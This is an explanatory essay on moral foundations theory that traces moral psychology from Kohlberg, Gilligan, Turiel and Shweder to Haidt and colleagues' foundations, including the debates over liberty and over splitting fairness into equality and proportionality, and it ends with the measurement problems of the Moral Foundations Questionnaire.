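# Moral Foundations Theory and the Range of Values People Invoke

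## What does it mean to say that morality is plural?

Moral foundations theory is a theory in social psychology about where moral judgment comes from and why it differs from person to person. According to the theory, people judge right and wrong by several distinct concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which cultures and individuals weigh differently. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the original list in 2004. Their list broke with an older tradition in which psychologists traced moral judgment to justice alone, or to justice and the welfare of individuals.

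The theory implies that morality is plural in some sense. But "morality is plural" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it often switch between these meanings.

### One theft and four claims

Suppose a woman sees her brother pocket a smartphone that someone has left on a café table. A police officer asks her whether she saw who took it, and that evening the family argues about what she should have told him. Her father thinks that a sister does not hand her brother to the police. Her mother thinks of the owner, who has a right to the phone. An uncle holds that people should answer a police officer truthfully, whoever the thief is. A cousin worries about what a criminal record would do to a nineteen-year-old. Between them they have cited loyalty, fairness, authority and care. (SPSP's *When Push Comes to Shove, Loyalty Trumps Justice*, an article from the Society for Personality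 and Social Psychology, opens with nearly the same case, with a friend in place of the brother.)

At a minimum, the family's argument shows that people cite many values, which hardly anyone disputes. But the values people cite may not be what produces their judgments. The father may speak of loyalty because he can't bear the thought of his son suffering, and the uncle may speak of the law because he expects lawbreaking to hurt people eventually. In that case, a single concern, harm, underlies everything the family said.

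Descriptive pluralism is the empirical claim that people's moral judgments rest on several distinct concerns, so that the father's loyalty is a source of judgment in its own right. Descriptive monists hold that all moral judgments rest on a single concern, which they usually identify as justice or sensitivity to harm. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, treat the disagreement as one about how many basic elements a psychologist needs to explain the whole range of moral judgment. Both positions are claims about minds, and experiments can count for or against them.

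Value pluralism is the philosophical claim that there are several basic values, none reducible to another. If it is true, the sister may fail something that matters, whatever she says. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, whom Graham and colleagues quote, thought that the number of human values was finite and offered 74, 122 and 27 as possible figures. Descriptive pluralism does not establish value pluralism. People could have five separate moral concerns, four of which were leftovers of evolution or upbringing that gave no one a moral reason to act. And a population that cared only about harm could be overlooking other values. Graham and colleagues take no side in the philosophical dispute and call their project "descriptive, not normative".

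Relativism is the claim that what is right depends on the culture. A relativist could think that the sister ought to keep quiet in a society that puts family first and speak up in one that puts the law first. A value pluralist need not agree, since loyalty and fairness might both bind everyone. In *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg (1971) recalls interviewing a graduate student about a man who steals a drug to save his dying wife. She approved of the theft because, she said, life is a universal human value if anything is. When he then asked whether there are any universal human values, she answered that all values are relative to one's culture. Kohlberg thought she had confused the fact that people hold different values with the claim that they ought to.

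Cultures differ over cases like the sister's. Baldwin, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, asked 361 Americans and 336 Japanese to imagine that they had seen someone they knew commit a crime and that a police officer then asked them about it. On a six-point scale of willingness to protect the offender, the Americans averaged 4.51 for a person close to them and the Japanese 3.56. For a distant acquaintance, the averages were much closer, at 3.45 and 3.15. Americans tended to think it loyal to keep quiet, while the Japanese were more likely than the Americans to think it loyal to tell the officer, so people can cite the same value for opposite answers. Both samples came from online work platforms and the crimes were imaginary, so the averages are a poor guide to what whole nations would do, and no result of this kind could show which group was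 right.

### Endorsing a value and invoking it

A researcher who wants to know what someone values can ask how far they agree with a statement such as "people should be loyal to their family". The researcher can also ask what they would do in a particular situation and why, and see whether they mention loyalty. The first method shows which values people endorse (those they agree with when asked), and the second shows which values they invoke (those they bring up unprompted as reasons).

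The values people endorse can easily differ from the ones they invoke. Agreeing with a value takes little effort, so a person can endorse a dozen in two minutes and invoke only a couple of them in a year of arguments. There may also be values that everyone endorses but nobody invokes, because they seem too obvious to mention.

*Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (2021) used 107,798 Facebook status updates from 2,691 English speakers to predict how the same people answered a questionnaire about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The predictions explained between 4 percent (for fairness) and 21 percent (for purity) of the variation in people's scores. Some of the shortfall is probably noise, since most status updates have nothing to do with morals and questionnaires have errors too. Still, a researcher who had only the posts would learn very little about how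 much their writers say they care about fairness when asked.

One kind of evidence therefore cannot simply replace the other, and the psychologists in this dispute collected different kinds. Kohlberg worked from the reasons people gave in interviews, while much of the later research uses questionnaires.

### Kohlberg's single principle

Graham and colleagues credit Kohlberg with founding the modern field of moral psychology. He and his co-workers followed 75 American boys from early adolescence onward and repeatedly gave them moral dilemmas to answer. In the best-known dilemma, a druggist charges $2,000 for a small dose of a cancer drug, ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz, whose wife is dying, can raise only about half the price, so he breaks into the shop to steal the drug. Kohlberg cared less about whether a boy approved of the theft than about how he argued for his answer, and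 he used these arguments to build a sequence of six stages of moral reasoning.

Kohlberg claimed that people in every culture move through six stages of moral reasoning in the same order and skip none, though many stop partway. At stage 1, a child thinks an act is wrong if it brings punishment. At stage 2, right action is whatever serves one's own needs, including trading favors where that helps. At stage 3, good behavior pleases or helps others, and at stage 4 it means doing one's duty, respecting authority and maintaining the social order. People at stage 5 argue from individual rights and from rules that a whole society has examined and agreed on, and people at stage 6 argue from universal principles of justice.

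Kohlberg's scheme of moral stages let him account for the variety of values that people cite. He asked boys in a Taiwanese village whether a man should steal food for his starving wife. Many said yes, because if she died he would have to pay for her funeral. In a village of the Atayal, an aboriginal people, funerals mattered less, and boys said he needed his wife to cook for him. Kohlberg saw the same stage 2 calculation in both answers. He thought that up to stage 4 a culture could put almost anything at the center of its morality, from honesty to courage in battle, and that people converge on justice only at the highest stages.

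Kohlberg dismissed the alternative, a list of approved character traits, as a "bag of virtues". He argued that each person has his own list, and that agreement on the names of virtues hides disagreement about what they mean, since what one person calls integrity another may call stubbornness. The Americans and Japanese who disagreed about what loyalty requires would have supported his argument. He thought justice avoided this problem because it is a principle for settling competing claims, not a trait. It requires treating every person's claim impartially.

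Kohlberg was therefore a monist in both senses. He thought that moral development both does and should lead to justice. His scheme places loyalty and respect for authority in the middle stages. For people at stages 5 and 6, as Graham and colleagues put it, authority and loyalty are justified only so far as they promote justice.

Kohlberg's evidence is strongest for the lower stages. According to a commentary printed with his *Stages of Moral Development* (1971), he and his colleagues later checked the sequence in 51 of the original boys, whom they had retested over 20 years. They found no skipped stages, and only about 6 percent of the boys showed signs of slipping back. But stage 5 never became common even among grown men, and Kohlberg dropped stage 6 while revising the scoring. He therefore had the fewest examples of people for the part of the theory in which justice stands alone. In isolated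 villages, researchers rarely found an adult above stage 3. Kohlberg thought this was because norms of care and empathy work very well in face-to-face life, so villagers meet little that would push them further. The villagers may also have reasoned well about matters his scale did not measure.

### Gilligan's objection and Turiel's boundary

Carol Gilligan, a psychologist at Harvard, raised a similar objection on behalf of women. Gilligan (1985) observes in *In a Different Voice* that Kohlberg based his stages on all-male data and then typically placed women at stage 3. The traits for which people had traditionally called women good, such as sensitivity to the needs of others, now marked them as morally immature. Gilligan asked women open questions about what morality meant to them, and four Radcliffe students each mentioned, without prompting, the wish not to hurt people.

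*Images of Relationship* (Gilligan, 2005), a reprinted chapter of her 1982 book, presents her best-known example, which compares how two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy, responded to the Heinz dilemma. Jake thought it was "sort of like a math problem with humans". He reasoned that a life is worth more than money, so Heinz should steal the drug, and that a judge would probably agree. Amy thought that Heinz should not steal, but that his wife should not die either. She worried that if he went to jail, no one would look after his wife when she fell ill again. She thought he and the druggist should talk until they found another way to pay. The interviewer kept repeating the questions, and Amy grew less and less sure of herself. She scored a full stage below Jake on Kohlberg's scale.

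Gilligan thinks Amy was answering a different question. The interviewer wanted to know whether Heinz should act, but Amy assumed he must and was working out how. Gilligan adds that she chose the example to show a problem of interpretation, not sex differences as such. This is prudent, because two children cannot show how girls and boys differ on average. Still, the interview illustrates how an interviewer with a fixed scoring scheme can mistake a different moral concern for a poor grasp of the expected one. Graham and colleagues report that Kohlberg eventually accepted that the ethic of care is distinct from the ethic of justice and does not derive from it.

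Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, disagreed with his teacher's view that young children see all rules alike, as things that adults enforce. He devised a test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes at length. The researcher tells a child about a misdeed, such as one pupil hitting another or a pupil chewing gum in class, and asks whether it is wrong. The researcher then asks whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong in another country. By age four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong and that chewing gum would not. Turiel called judgments like the one about hitting moral and judgments like the one about gum conventional.

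Turiel held that moral rules all concern harm, justice or rights, and Turiel and Banas (2020), in *The Development of Moral and Social Judgments*, still define morality by welfare, justice and rights. Welfare leaves room for Gilligan's care, so Turiel was not strictly a monist. But on his definition a rule about mourning, diet or obedience is only a convention unless breaking it hurts or wrongs somebody. Most current definitions of morality include concerns about welfare, rights, justice and fairness, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

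Turiel presented this boundary as a discovery, but one of his own studies makes that hard to accept. In 1991 he and two colleagues asked American high school and college students about incest. A substantial number judged it wrong in every country and regardless of the law, which makes the judgment moral by Turiel's test. But they typically appealed to custom or to what is normal, natural or religiously ordained, not to harm. The researchers decided not to call these judgments moral. Excluding such judgments guarantees in advance the finding that all moral judgments concern harm, justice or rights.

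### Shweder's three ethics

The anthropologist Richard Shweder argued that Kohlberg, Gilligan and Turiel had all studied the same part of morality, the one that secular Western societies have worked out in most detail. He concluded from his research in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar that people around the world speak one or more of three moral languages. The first, the ethic of autonomy, uses the concepts of harm, rights and justice to protect individuals. The second, the ethic of community, uses duty, respect and loyalty to preserve institutions and the social order. The third, the ethic of divinity, uses purity, sanctity and sin to protect what is divine in each person from degradation.

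In the argument about the phone, the mother and the cousin appealed to autonomy, and the father and the uncle appealed to community. A grandmother who said that the theft had stained the boy's soul would have been appealing to divinity. Kohlberg had heard similar reasons from a boy he calls Richard, who said at sixteen that mercy killing destroys something sacred because life comes from God. Kohlberg scored that answer at stage 4. At twenty-four, Richard spoke instead of the inherent worth of the individual, and Kohlberg scored him at stage 6. Shweder's scheme allows a different description, that Richard had switched from divinity to autonomy. Showing that his moral reasoning had also advanced would require a further argument.

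Shweder's Hindu participants condemned a son who ate chicken the day after his father's death, and they treated the act as a moral offense although it had no obvious victim. Turiel and his colleagues replied that these participants believed the meal would keep the father's soul from salvation. Given that belief, the son does grave harm, so the judgment fits Turiel's definition. The dispute is over whether people who cite many values also judge by several distinct concerns, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry treats it as unresolved. Two recent studies by Berniūnas and colleagues favor Shweder. They asked participants whether anyone was harmed, and participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many of the acts they called harmless.

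If Shweder is right, many psychologists missed two of the three languages, perhaps partly because of whom they studied. Psychologists draw most of their participants from populations they call WEIRD, which *Decoding morality across cultures* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) expands as Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. If people in such societies talk about right and wrong mainly in terms of harm and rights, a researcher who interviews only them will hear little else. For example, before Baldwin and colleagues went to Japan, psychologists had run some 25 experiments on protecting friends and relatives, with nearly 9,000 participants, all in American settings. They could not have learned from those results that people elsewhere might see loyalty differently.

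Wider sampling does not solve the problem by itself. Kohlberg interviewed boys in Mexico, Taiwan, Turkey and Yucatan, but he scored their answers using stages he had derived from American boys. These interviews could place a boy higher or lower on that scale, but they could not add a stage to it.

Shweder's categories are also limited. Graham and colleagues point out that he designed them to sort what people say when they talk about morality. Haidt, who had worked with Shweder, and Joseph took up the question of whether separate psychological mechanisms lie behind the three languages, and why humans would have such mechanisms.

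## What does moral foundations theory claim?

Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, began their search for such mechanisms by comparing five earlier works. Two described what all human societies share, two described how values vary between cultures (including Shweder's three ethics), and one, by the primatologist Frans de Waal, described the building blocks of morality in other primates. From each work they listed the kinds of social situation that people or chimpanzees react to as clearly good or bad. They then counted how many of the five works included each kind.

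Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy got all five votes. Purity got fewer, but Haidt and Joseph added it because so many traditional societies have moral rules about eating, sex, menstruation and handling corpses. They mentioned loyalty only in a footnote, as the best candidate for a fifth foundation. Their first list therefore had four foundations, although Graham and colleagues later described it as having five. Haidt and Graham (2007) already treated loyalty as a separate foundation in *When morality opposes justice*.

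Five works are a thin basis for a theory of human morality, and they were not independent, since Haidt had worked with two of the five authors. Graham and colleagues acknowledge the common complaint that the list is arbitrary. The tally was a reasonable way to find candidate foundations, but it could not show that any was innate.

Haidt and Joseph compared their candidate foundations to taste receptors. People everywhere have the same few kinds of receptor, yet cuisines differ enormously. Similarly, a few innate sensitivities might underlie very different moralities. Each sensitivity would have evolved to detect certain things, its original triggers, and would now respond to a wider range, its current triggers. The table follows Graham and colleagues' 2013 version.

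| Foundation | Adaptive problem | Original trigger | Modern trigger | Typical emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting and caring for children | Suffering, distress or need in one's own child | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation, deception | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Anger, gratitude, guilt |
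| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | A threat or challenge to the group | Sports teams, nations | Group pride, rage at traitors |
| Authority | Forming useful relationships within hierarchies | Signs of high and low rank | Bosses, respected professionals | Respect, fear |
| Purity | Avoiding communicable diseases | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, sexual behavior that people regard as deviant | Disgust |

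In the case of care, for example, mothers who quickly noticed a child's distress raised more surviving children than mothers who did not, so a readiness to notice distress spread. That readiness also responds to anything with a child's proportions, including a stuffed animal. Similarly, in the case of fairness, a man who puts a dollar into a vending machine and gets no soda may feel cheated, even though a machine cannot cheat anyone.

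### Four claims that could fail separately

Graham and colleagues reduce the theory to four claims and accept that psychologists would have to abandon it if evidence disproved any one of them. This standard is demanding, because if each claim were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the whole theory would have only about a 41 percent chance of being true.

Nativism is the claim that the human mind comes with a "first draft" of morality. Graham and colleagues define innate as "organized in advance of experience", so experience can still revise the draft heavily. They illustrate this with an experiment in which Susan Mineka and Michael Cook showed young rhesus monkeys, which had shown no fear of snakes, a video of an adult monkey reacting fearfully to a plastic snake. After one viewing, the young monkeys feared it too. A video of an adult reacting fearfully to plastic flowers had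 no such effect. If morality works in the same way, children should pick up some moral reactions far more easily than others. Graham and colleagues expect children to learn revenge from a few examples, but think they may not learn to love their enemies even after twenty years of Sunday lessons.

A concern can appear in every society without being innate. Graham and colleagues point out that all societies have found ways to carry water, and that they may have invented turn-taking in the same way, by thinking about a shared problem. Studies of infants are better evidence for nativism. Babies prefer puppets that help others to puppets that harm others, before anyone could have taught them much about helping or harming. But such studies cover care, fairness and loyalty, and in 2013 Graham and colleagues knew of none on authority or purity. If nativism were false, the theory's other three claims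 could still be true. Children might learn five separate concerns from adults and later apply them without thinking.

Kevin Smith and colleagues tested the theory on Australian twins and found that people's scores on the foundations were neither heritable nor stable over time. Haidt, in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, answered "Probably". The twin result is less damaging to nativism than it sounds, because heritability is the share of the differences between people that their genetic differences account for. An innate first draft that everyone shares could therefore show no heritability. Still, Graham and colleagues had counted the heritability of personality traits among the successes of nativism, and it would be odd to accept such evidence only when it supports nativism.

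The second claim is that cultural learning shapes how the innate foundations develop. Children in traditional Hindu households often have to bow to elders, guests and gods. A girl raised this way will, as an adult, start to bow almost automatically when she first meets a respected politician. A girl from a secular American home gets no such practice and may reach adulthood with little sense of rank. According to the theory, both girls were born equally ready to learn about authority, so each should have developed the other's habits if they had swapped homes at birth. Psychologists in Kohlberg's tradition would object that children work out much of morality for themselves by dealing with other children. If they are right, upbringing explains less of the moral variety among people than the theory implies, but the foundations could still be innate, intuitive and several in number.

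Intuitionism, the third claim, comes from the social intuitionist model, which Haidt published in 2001. He defined a moral intuition as a feeling of approval or disapproval that appears suddenly, without awareness of weighing evidence. The judgment follows from the feeling, and reasoning mostly comes afterwards, when someone has to explain or defend the judgment to others. Haidt compares the process to judging beauty. The model is "social" because one person's arguments can change another's judgment, usually by prompting a new intuition.

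If intuitionism is true, people should judge quickly and often keep their judgment after they have run out of reasons. Haidt and Joseph report that most people decide within a second or two whether Heinz should steal the drug, and that students who feel disgust at a story about eating a dead pet dog struggle to justify their reaction. On this view, the moral reasoning Kohlberg spent his career studying is driven by emotion.

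However, the speed of moral judgments is weaker evidence for intuitionism than it looks. The psychologist Darcia Narvaez argues that intuition and reasoning interact, and that either can lead. Moral expertise often starts as conscious deliberation and becomes automatic with practice, so a judgment that takes one second may rest on years of earlier thought. Graham and colleagues concede that they have paid too much attention to the first judgment and too little to how judgments improve. Even if intuitionism were false, the theory's other claims could still be true, since people might reason carefully from five innate concerns.

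The last claim, pluralism, is that humans evolved many moral foundations because they faced many recurring social problems. According to *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains* (2020), this implies that each mechanism should process information in its own way, depending on the problem it evolved to solve. Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe found a difference of this kind. People in their study cared much more about whether an assault was intentional than about whether an act of incest was.

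The first three claims could all be true even if pluralism were false. For example, babies might be born with one intuitive sensitivity to harm, and cultures might teach them to see harm in different places. Pluralism does not depend on the other claims either. Shweder thought that people speak three moral languages, and his view did not require a theory of innate mechanisms.

### From a burning flag to a value

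Suppose a woman sees a man burn their country's flag to protest against a war. (Haidt's experiments used a similar case, mentioned in The Believer's interview with him, in which someone cleans a toilet with a national flag.) Loyalty evolved in response to threats to one's own group, which were its original trigger. The woman has learned to connect the flag with her group through school ceremonies, football matches and her grandfather's funeral, so the flag has become a current trigger for her.

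A woman sees a man burning a flag, feels a flash of anger, and in that moment judges that he is doing wrong. She starts to reason only later, when a colleague asks what was so bad about it. She might say that soldiers died for that flag, which invokes loyalty, the value that produced her judgment. But if she knows that her colleague has no patience with patriotism, she may say instead that the fire could have hurt somebody. A researcher who wrote down that answer would record a concern for care, although her judgment came from loyalty.

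The colleague replies that the man's brother was killed in the war. The woman pictures him grieving, feels some compassion, and judges him less harshly. According to the model, arguments change minds by giving people something new to react to, as the colleague's reply did here. Logic may have had little to do with her change of mind.

Another witness to the same flag burning might instead see it as defiling something sacred, or might object mainly to the defiance of the state. Researchers therefore cannot use the theory to predict which foundation an act will trigger unless they also know what the witness has learned.

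Researchers can look at the emotion instead of the stated reason, but emotions are imperfect guides. Peter Cannon and colleagues measured people's facial muscle activity as they responded to moral violations. The muscle that people use to express disgust was most active for violations of purity, as the theory predicts, but violations of fairness came second. A look of disgust at the burning flag would therefore not prove that the person objected on grounds of purity.

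### Does liberty qualify?

Nearly a decade after the first list, Graham and colleagues published five criteria for counting a concern as a foundation:

1. People commonly apply the concern to third parties, condemning acts that do not affect them personally.
2. Violations set off quick, automatic feelings.
3. The concern is widespread across cultures, though it need not be universal.
4. Studies of young children or other primates give evidence of innate preparedness.
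5. An existing evolutionary model explains how the concern gave its bearers an advantage.

A candidate must also be distinct from the foundations already on the list. The political psychologist John Jost proposed liberty, the concern that people should not dominate or oppress others. Outside the Beltway's *Why Moral Persuasion is So Hard* quotes the theorists describing liberty as the resentment people feel toward those who dominate them and restrict their freedom. The theorists add that liberty often conflicts with authority.

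Liberty does well on the first two criteria. People condemn tyrants they will never meet, and most immediately dislike a bully. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm's work is useful evidence for the third. He found that hunter-gatherers are generally egalitarian because they actively hold down men who try to dominate the group. Graham and colleagues cite Boehm to explain why authority might be innate even though hunter-gatherers show so little of it, but his findings support liberty at least as well. They also suggest a model for the fifth criterion, in which people who joined forces against a dominant male kept more food and mates for themselves, though the model still needs detail.

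The fourth criterion is harder to meet, and Graham and colleagues leave the evidence on liberty to future research. But purity does not meet it either. They write that they know of no sign of purity in other primates and no research on it in infants, yet they keep it on the list. They treat the criteria much as the psychologist Paul Ekman treated his for basic emotions, which some emotions meet fully and others only in part. This is a sensible way to describe a messy subject, but it means that the criteria cannot exclude liberty without also excluding purity.

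The remaining question is whether liberty is a distinct concern. Anger at a bully could be care for the victim, and a wish to be left alone could be self-interest. The best evidence against both readings comes from libertarians, who value liberty as an end in itself and give less weight to many of the concerns that liberals and conservatives share or dispute. If liberty were only a form of care, the people who value it most should also value care highly. Graham and colleagues found that the five foundations did not adequately describe libertarians. Haidt suggested in 2012 that liberty should count as a sixth foundation, but it remained a candidate, and the sixth foundation later added to the main questionnaire was a different one.

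### Why fairness became two foundations

Three friends paint a house for $600. One works six hours and the others work three hours each. If they split the money equally, each gets $200. If they split it by hours, the first gets $300 and the others $150 each. Both divisions are fair in some sense, and researchers whose questionnaire mentions only "fairness" cannot tell which sense a respondent has in mind.

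In 2013 Graham and colleagues regarded equality as a special case of proportional reward, so they did not think it needed its own foundation. On their view, when everyone has contributed equally, everyone should get the same, and whoever takes more is cheating. This works for the painters when they work equal hours, but it does not explain why people think citizens should have equal votes whatever they have contributed, or why someone might still want the $200 split.

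Ravi Iyer, one of the psychologists who developed the theory, had already pointed out in 2009 that its measures of fairness centered on equality, which people often support out of care for others, and neglected reward according to contribution. Someone who firmly believes that people should keep what they earn could therefore get a low fairness score. In *Haidt Responds*, a reply to a blogger's questions, Haidt explains that the theorists had set out to understand differences between cultures. When they applied the theory to politics, they saw that they had missed something about liberty and that fairness was more complex than justice and equality.

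Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, therefore replaced fairness with two foundations. Equality calls for equal treatment, an equal say and equal shares. Proportionality calls for rewards and punishments that match each person's effort, merit or guilt. They chose "proportionality" over the older term "equity" because many people now use "equity" to mean equal outcomes across groups.

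Atari and colleagues stress that equality and proportionality are separate foundations, not opposite ends of one scale. A voter may want hard work to pay and also want the state to reduce inequality, and a low score on one foundation does not imply a high score on the other. They also had statistical evidence for the separation from 25 populations. The evidence from children is less clear. Graham and colleagues cite a study in which three-year-olds shared rewards equally, but only when both children had worked together to earn them. This result fits either principle, because both would give equal shares for equal work.

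### What is innate, and how?

In 2011 Christopher Suhler and the philosopher Patricia Churchland published the most direct attack on the theory's nativism. They argued that the theory relied heavily on the terms "innate" and "module" without making their meanings clear. A module, as Haidt and Joseph used the term, is a specialized mental mechanism that responds quickly and automatically to a particular kind of input. Suhler and Churchland asked what such modules are in the brain and how they develop. They held that a nativist theory is "hand waving" unless it is supported by, or at least consistent with, findings from genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology. They also thought the list of foundations was contrived, and suggested industry and modesty as further candidates.

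Haidt and Joseph replied that the demand for genetic evidence was too strict. Graham and colleagues made the same argument by comparison with height. In 2013, they wrote, nobody could find a set of genes that together explained even 5 percent of the variation in people's height, and culture affects loyalty far more than it affects height. They argued that requiring genetic evidence would have ruled out nativism throughout psychology. They accepted developmental psychology as a fair test and admitted that some of their earlier explanations had been vague.

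The theorists later gave a more detailed account of modules and made the theory less dependent on it. They borrowed from the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who thinks that many of the modules babies have at or soon after birth are "learning modules", which generate more specific ones as a child grows up. The Hindu girl's bowing would be one of these later products. But Graham and colleagues add that a reader can reject modules and still accept the theory, as long as they accept that the mind has some moral organization before experience.

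Braicovich (2022), in *Under- and Overspecification in Moral Foundation Theory*, agrees with Haidt and Joseph about the genes but not about the brain. He argues that the theory must at least be consistent with what neuroscientists know, even if nobody can yet describe the neural basis of loyalty. He also suspects that the retreat from modules was convenient, because two decades of criticism of the theory no longer applied to it.

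Braicovich also asks how a current trigger, such as the burning flag, comes to set off a mechanism that evolved for something else. If the woman in the square must notice, even unconsciously, that burning a flag resembles an attack on her group, she needs considerable powers of abstraction. Yet the theorists trace every foundation except purity to ancestors that humans share with other primates, and those ancestors presumably lacked such powers. If she does not notice a resemblance, the theorists need another explanation of why flags became triggers and curtains did not. Simple association might explain the flag, since she has seen it at so many group occasions, but Haidt and his colleagues have not settled on an answer. *Conceptualizations of Knowledge in Structuring Approaches to Moral Development* (2021) similarly objects that Graham and colleagues say psychologists should now discuss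 how exactly moral knowledge is innate, but do not explain how it is.

Suhler and Churchland asked for too much in demanding genetic evidence, but they were right that the theory is underspecified. The phrase "organized in advance of experience" is clear enough when an experimenter can compare snakes with flowers. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment on children for authority or purity, so this part of the theory is still more a research program than a finding.

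### Can anyone test a list that stays open?

Graham and colleagues have never claimed that their list is complete. They write that they do not know how many foundations there are: maybe only five, "but certainly more than one". In 2007 they offered $1,000 to anyone who could demonstrate another foundation or show that they should merge or drop an existing one. Nobody won the full prize in the two years it was open, but Graham and colleagues paid $500 each for three promising proposals. Jost proposed liberty, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner proposed ownership, and Elizabeth Shulman and Andrew Mastronarde proposed a concern about waste, particularly when a group is working toward a shared goal.

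A drawback of this openness is that no omission can prove the list wrong. If a researcher discovers a moral concern that fits none of the foundations, the theorists can add it and count the discovery as progress instead of a refutation. Graham and colleagues compare the problem to counting planets, where astronomers had to decide which of the many objects circling the sun were important enough to include. The comparison is fair, but in making it they concede that the length of the list is partly a matter of convenience.

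Evidence can still count against the theory in other ways. The theory claims that there is more than one foundation, so it would fail if a single process explained every moral judgment. Individual foundations can also be tested. Iyer questioned whether loyalty and authority are worth separating, since both involve putting the group's interests before one's own. If people who care about one always care about the other, and the same acts trigger both, the theorists should merge them. Testing this requires good measures of each foundation, but Graham and colleagues admit that most of the work on the theory up to 2013 relied on a single questionnaire.

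## How are the moral foundations measured?

Most of that work uses the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Jesse Graham and his colleagues published in 2011. Researchers now call it the MFQ-1. It has 30 items in two parts, with six items for each of the five original foundations.

In the relevance part, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One fairness item is "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others". In the judgment part, respondents rate how much they agree with moral statements, again from 0 to 5. One purity item is "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". The score for a foundation is the average of its six answers.

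Suppose that a respondent called Nora answers as follows.

| Foundation | Relevance answers | Judgment answers | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5, 4, 4 | 4, 5, 5 | 27 | 4.5 |
| Fairness | 5, 4, 4 | 4, 3, 4 | 24 | 4.0 |
| Loyalty | 2, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 3 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Authority | 1, 1, 2 | 3, 3, 2 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Purity | 1, 0, 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 9 | 1.5 |

Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals. They call loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations because these hold groups together. Nora averages 4.25 on the individualizing foundations and 2.0 on the binding ones, so a researcher would say her morality is mainly individualizing.

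Nora's loyalty score of 2.5 combines different results from the two parts of the questionnaire. She called loyalty fairly irrelevant to her thinking but mostly agreed with statements in favor of it. For the relevance items, she has to report what goes on in her mind when she judges, which she may not know if Haidt is right that judgments come from sudden intuitions.

### Reliability, factors and response bias

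Reliability is the consistency of a measure. A bathroom scale that shows three different weights within a minute is unreliable. With a questionnaire, researchers usually check whether people who give high answers to one question also give high answers to the other questions meant to measure the same thing. They express the result as a coefficient called alpha or omega, which normally lies between 0 and 1. By convention, they want at least .70. A reliability of .64 means, roughly, that a third of the variation in people's scores is measurement error.

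Factor analysis finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. For example, if pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry, and fast sprinters also jump far, but math marks are only weakly related to sprinting, the analysis will find two factors. Moral foundations theory predicts five factors in the MFQ-1. A researcher can impose that grouping and calculate the model's fit, which is how closely it reproduces the real pattern of answers. Wild, Fobi and Möhring use two common cut-offs for fit, among others, in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*. The CFI, an index of fit, should be at least .95, and the RMSEA, a measure of error, should be at most .06.

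Response bias is a tendency to answer toward one end of a scale whatever the item says, as when a polite respondent agrees with everything. Researchers can guard against it by mixing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "It pains me when I see someone ignoring the needs of another human being", raises the score. Agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "It is not my problem that someone else has suffered in their life", lowers it. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who marks 5 for both gets a 5 for the first and, after the researcher flips the scale, a 1 for the second, which averages to 3. If both items had been forward-keyed, marking 5 for both would have produced the highest possible score for care.

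Reverse-keyed items can fail too. Atari and colleagues tested the item about other people's suffering in the United States and India. Americans who agreed with it tended to have lower care scores on the MFQ-1 (a correlation of -.35), but the correlation was almost zero among Indians (-.05). Such a large difference suggests that the questionnaire may lack measurement invariance, the condition that it works the same way in different groups, which is needed to compare their scores.

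Researchers test for measurement invariance in steps. They check first that the same items group together in each population, then that each item is tied to its factor equally strongly across populations, and then that people with the same level of concern give the same answers wherever they live. Many methodologists think comparing two countries' averages requires all three, though Wild and colleagues describe a lively dispute about how strict to be.

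### What went wrong with the MFQ-1

Graham and his co-workers found that five factors fitted their English-language data better than one or two, and researchers in several other countries agreed. But Atari and colleagues, who include Graham and Haidt, acknowledge that the fit in all these studies was substantially below the usual thresholds. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, retested the existing models and confirmed that they fit poorly.

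Other researchers did not find the five factors. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, De Buck and Pauwels (2023) could not recover the factors from 1,496 students' answers to a Dutch translation of the 20-item short form. In *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, Harper and Rhodes studied British voters and proposed broader factors such as compassion and traditionalism.

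Some of this trouble comes from the format of the questions rather than the theory. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analyzed five samples totaling 464,229 people. The fit improved greatly once their model allowed for the difference between relevance items and judgment items. For example, Nora's three relevance answers on loyalty resemble her relevance answers on authority more than her judgments about loyalty, and a model containing only foundations can't represent that pattern. The poor fit is therefore weak evidence against the five foundations, but it is a good reason to be wary of scores from this questionnaire.

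The low reliability is harder to excuse. In a sample of 840 Americans and Indians, Atari and colleagues found reliability coefficients of .66 for care and .64 for fairness, against .79 for loyalty, .78 for authority and .86 for purity. They report that outside WEIRD populations, reliability is usually especially low for care and fairness, and typically below .70 for loyalty and authority as well. So the MFQ-1 is least reliable for the two concerns that almost all psychologists accept as moral. This may also be one reason fairness was the hardest score to predict in the 2021 study of Facebook posts.

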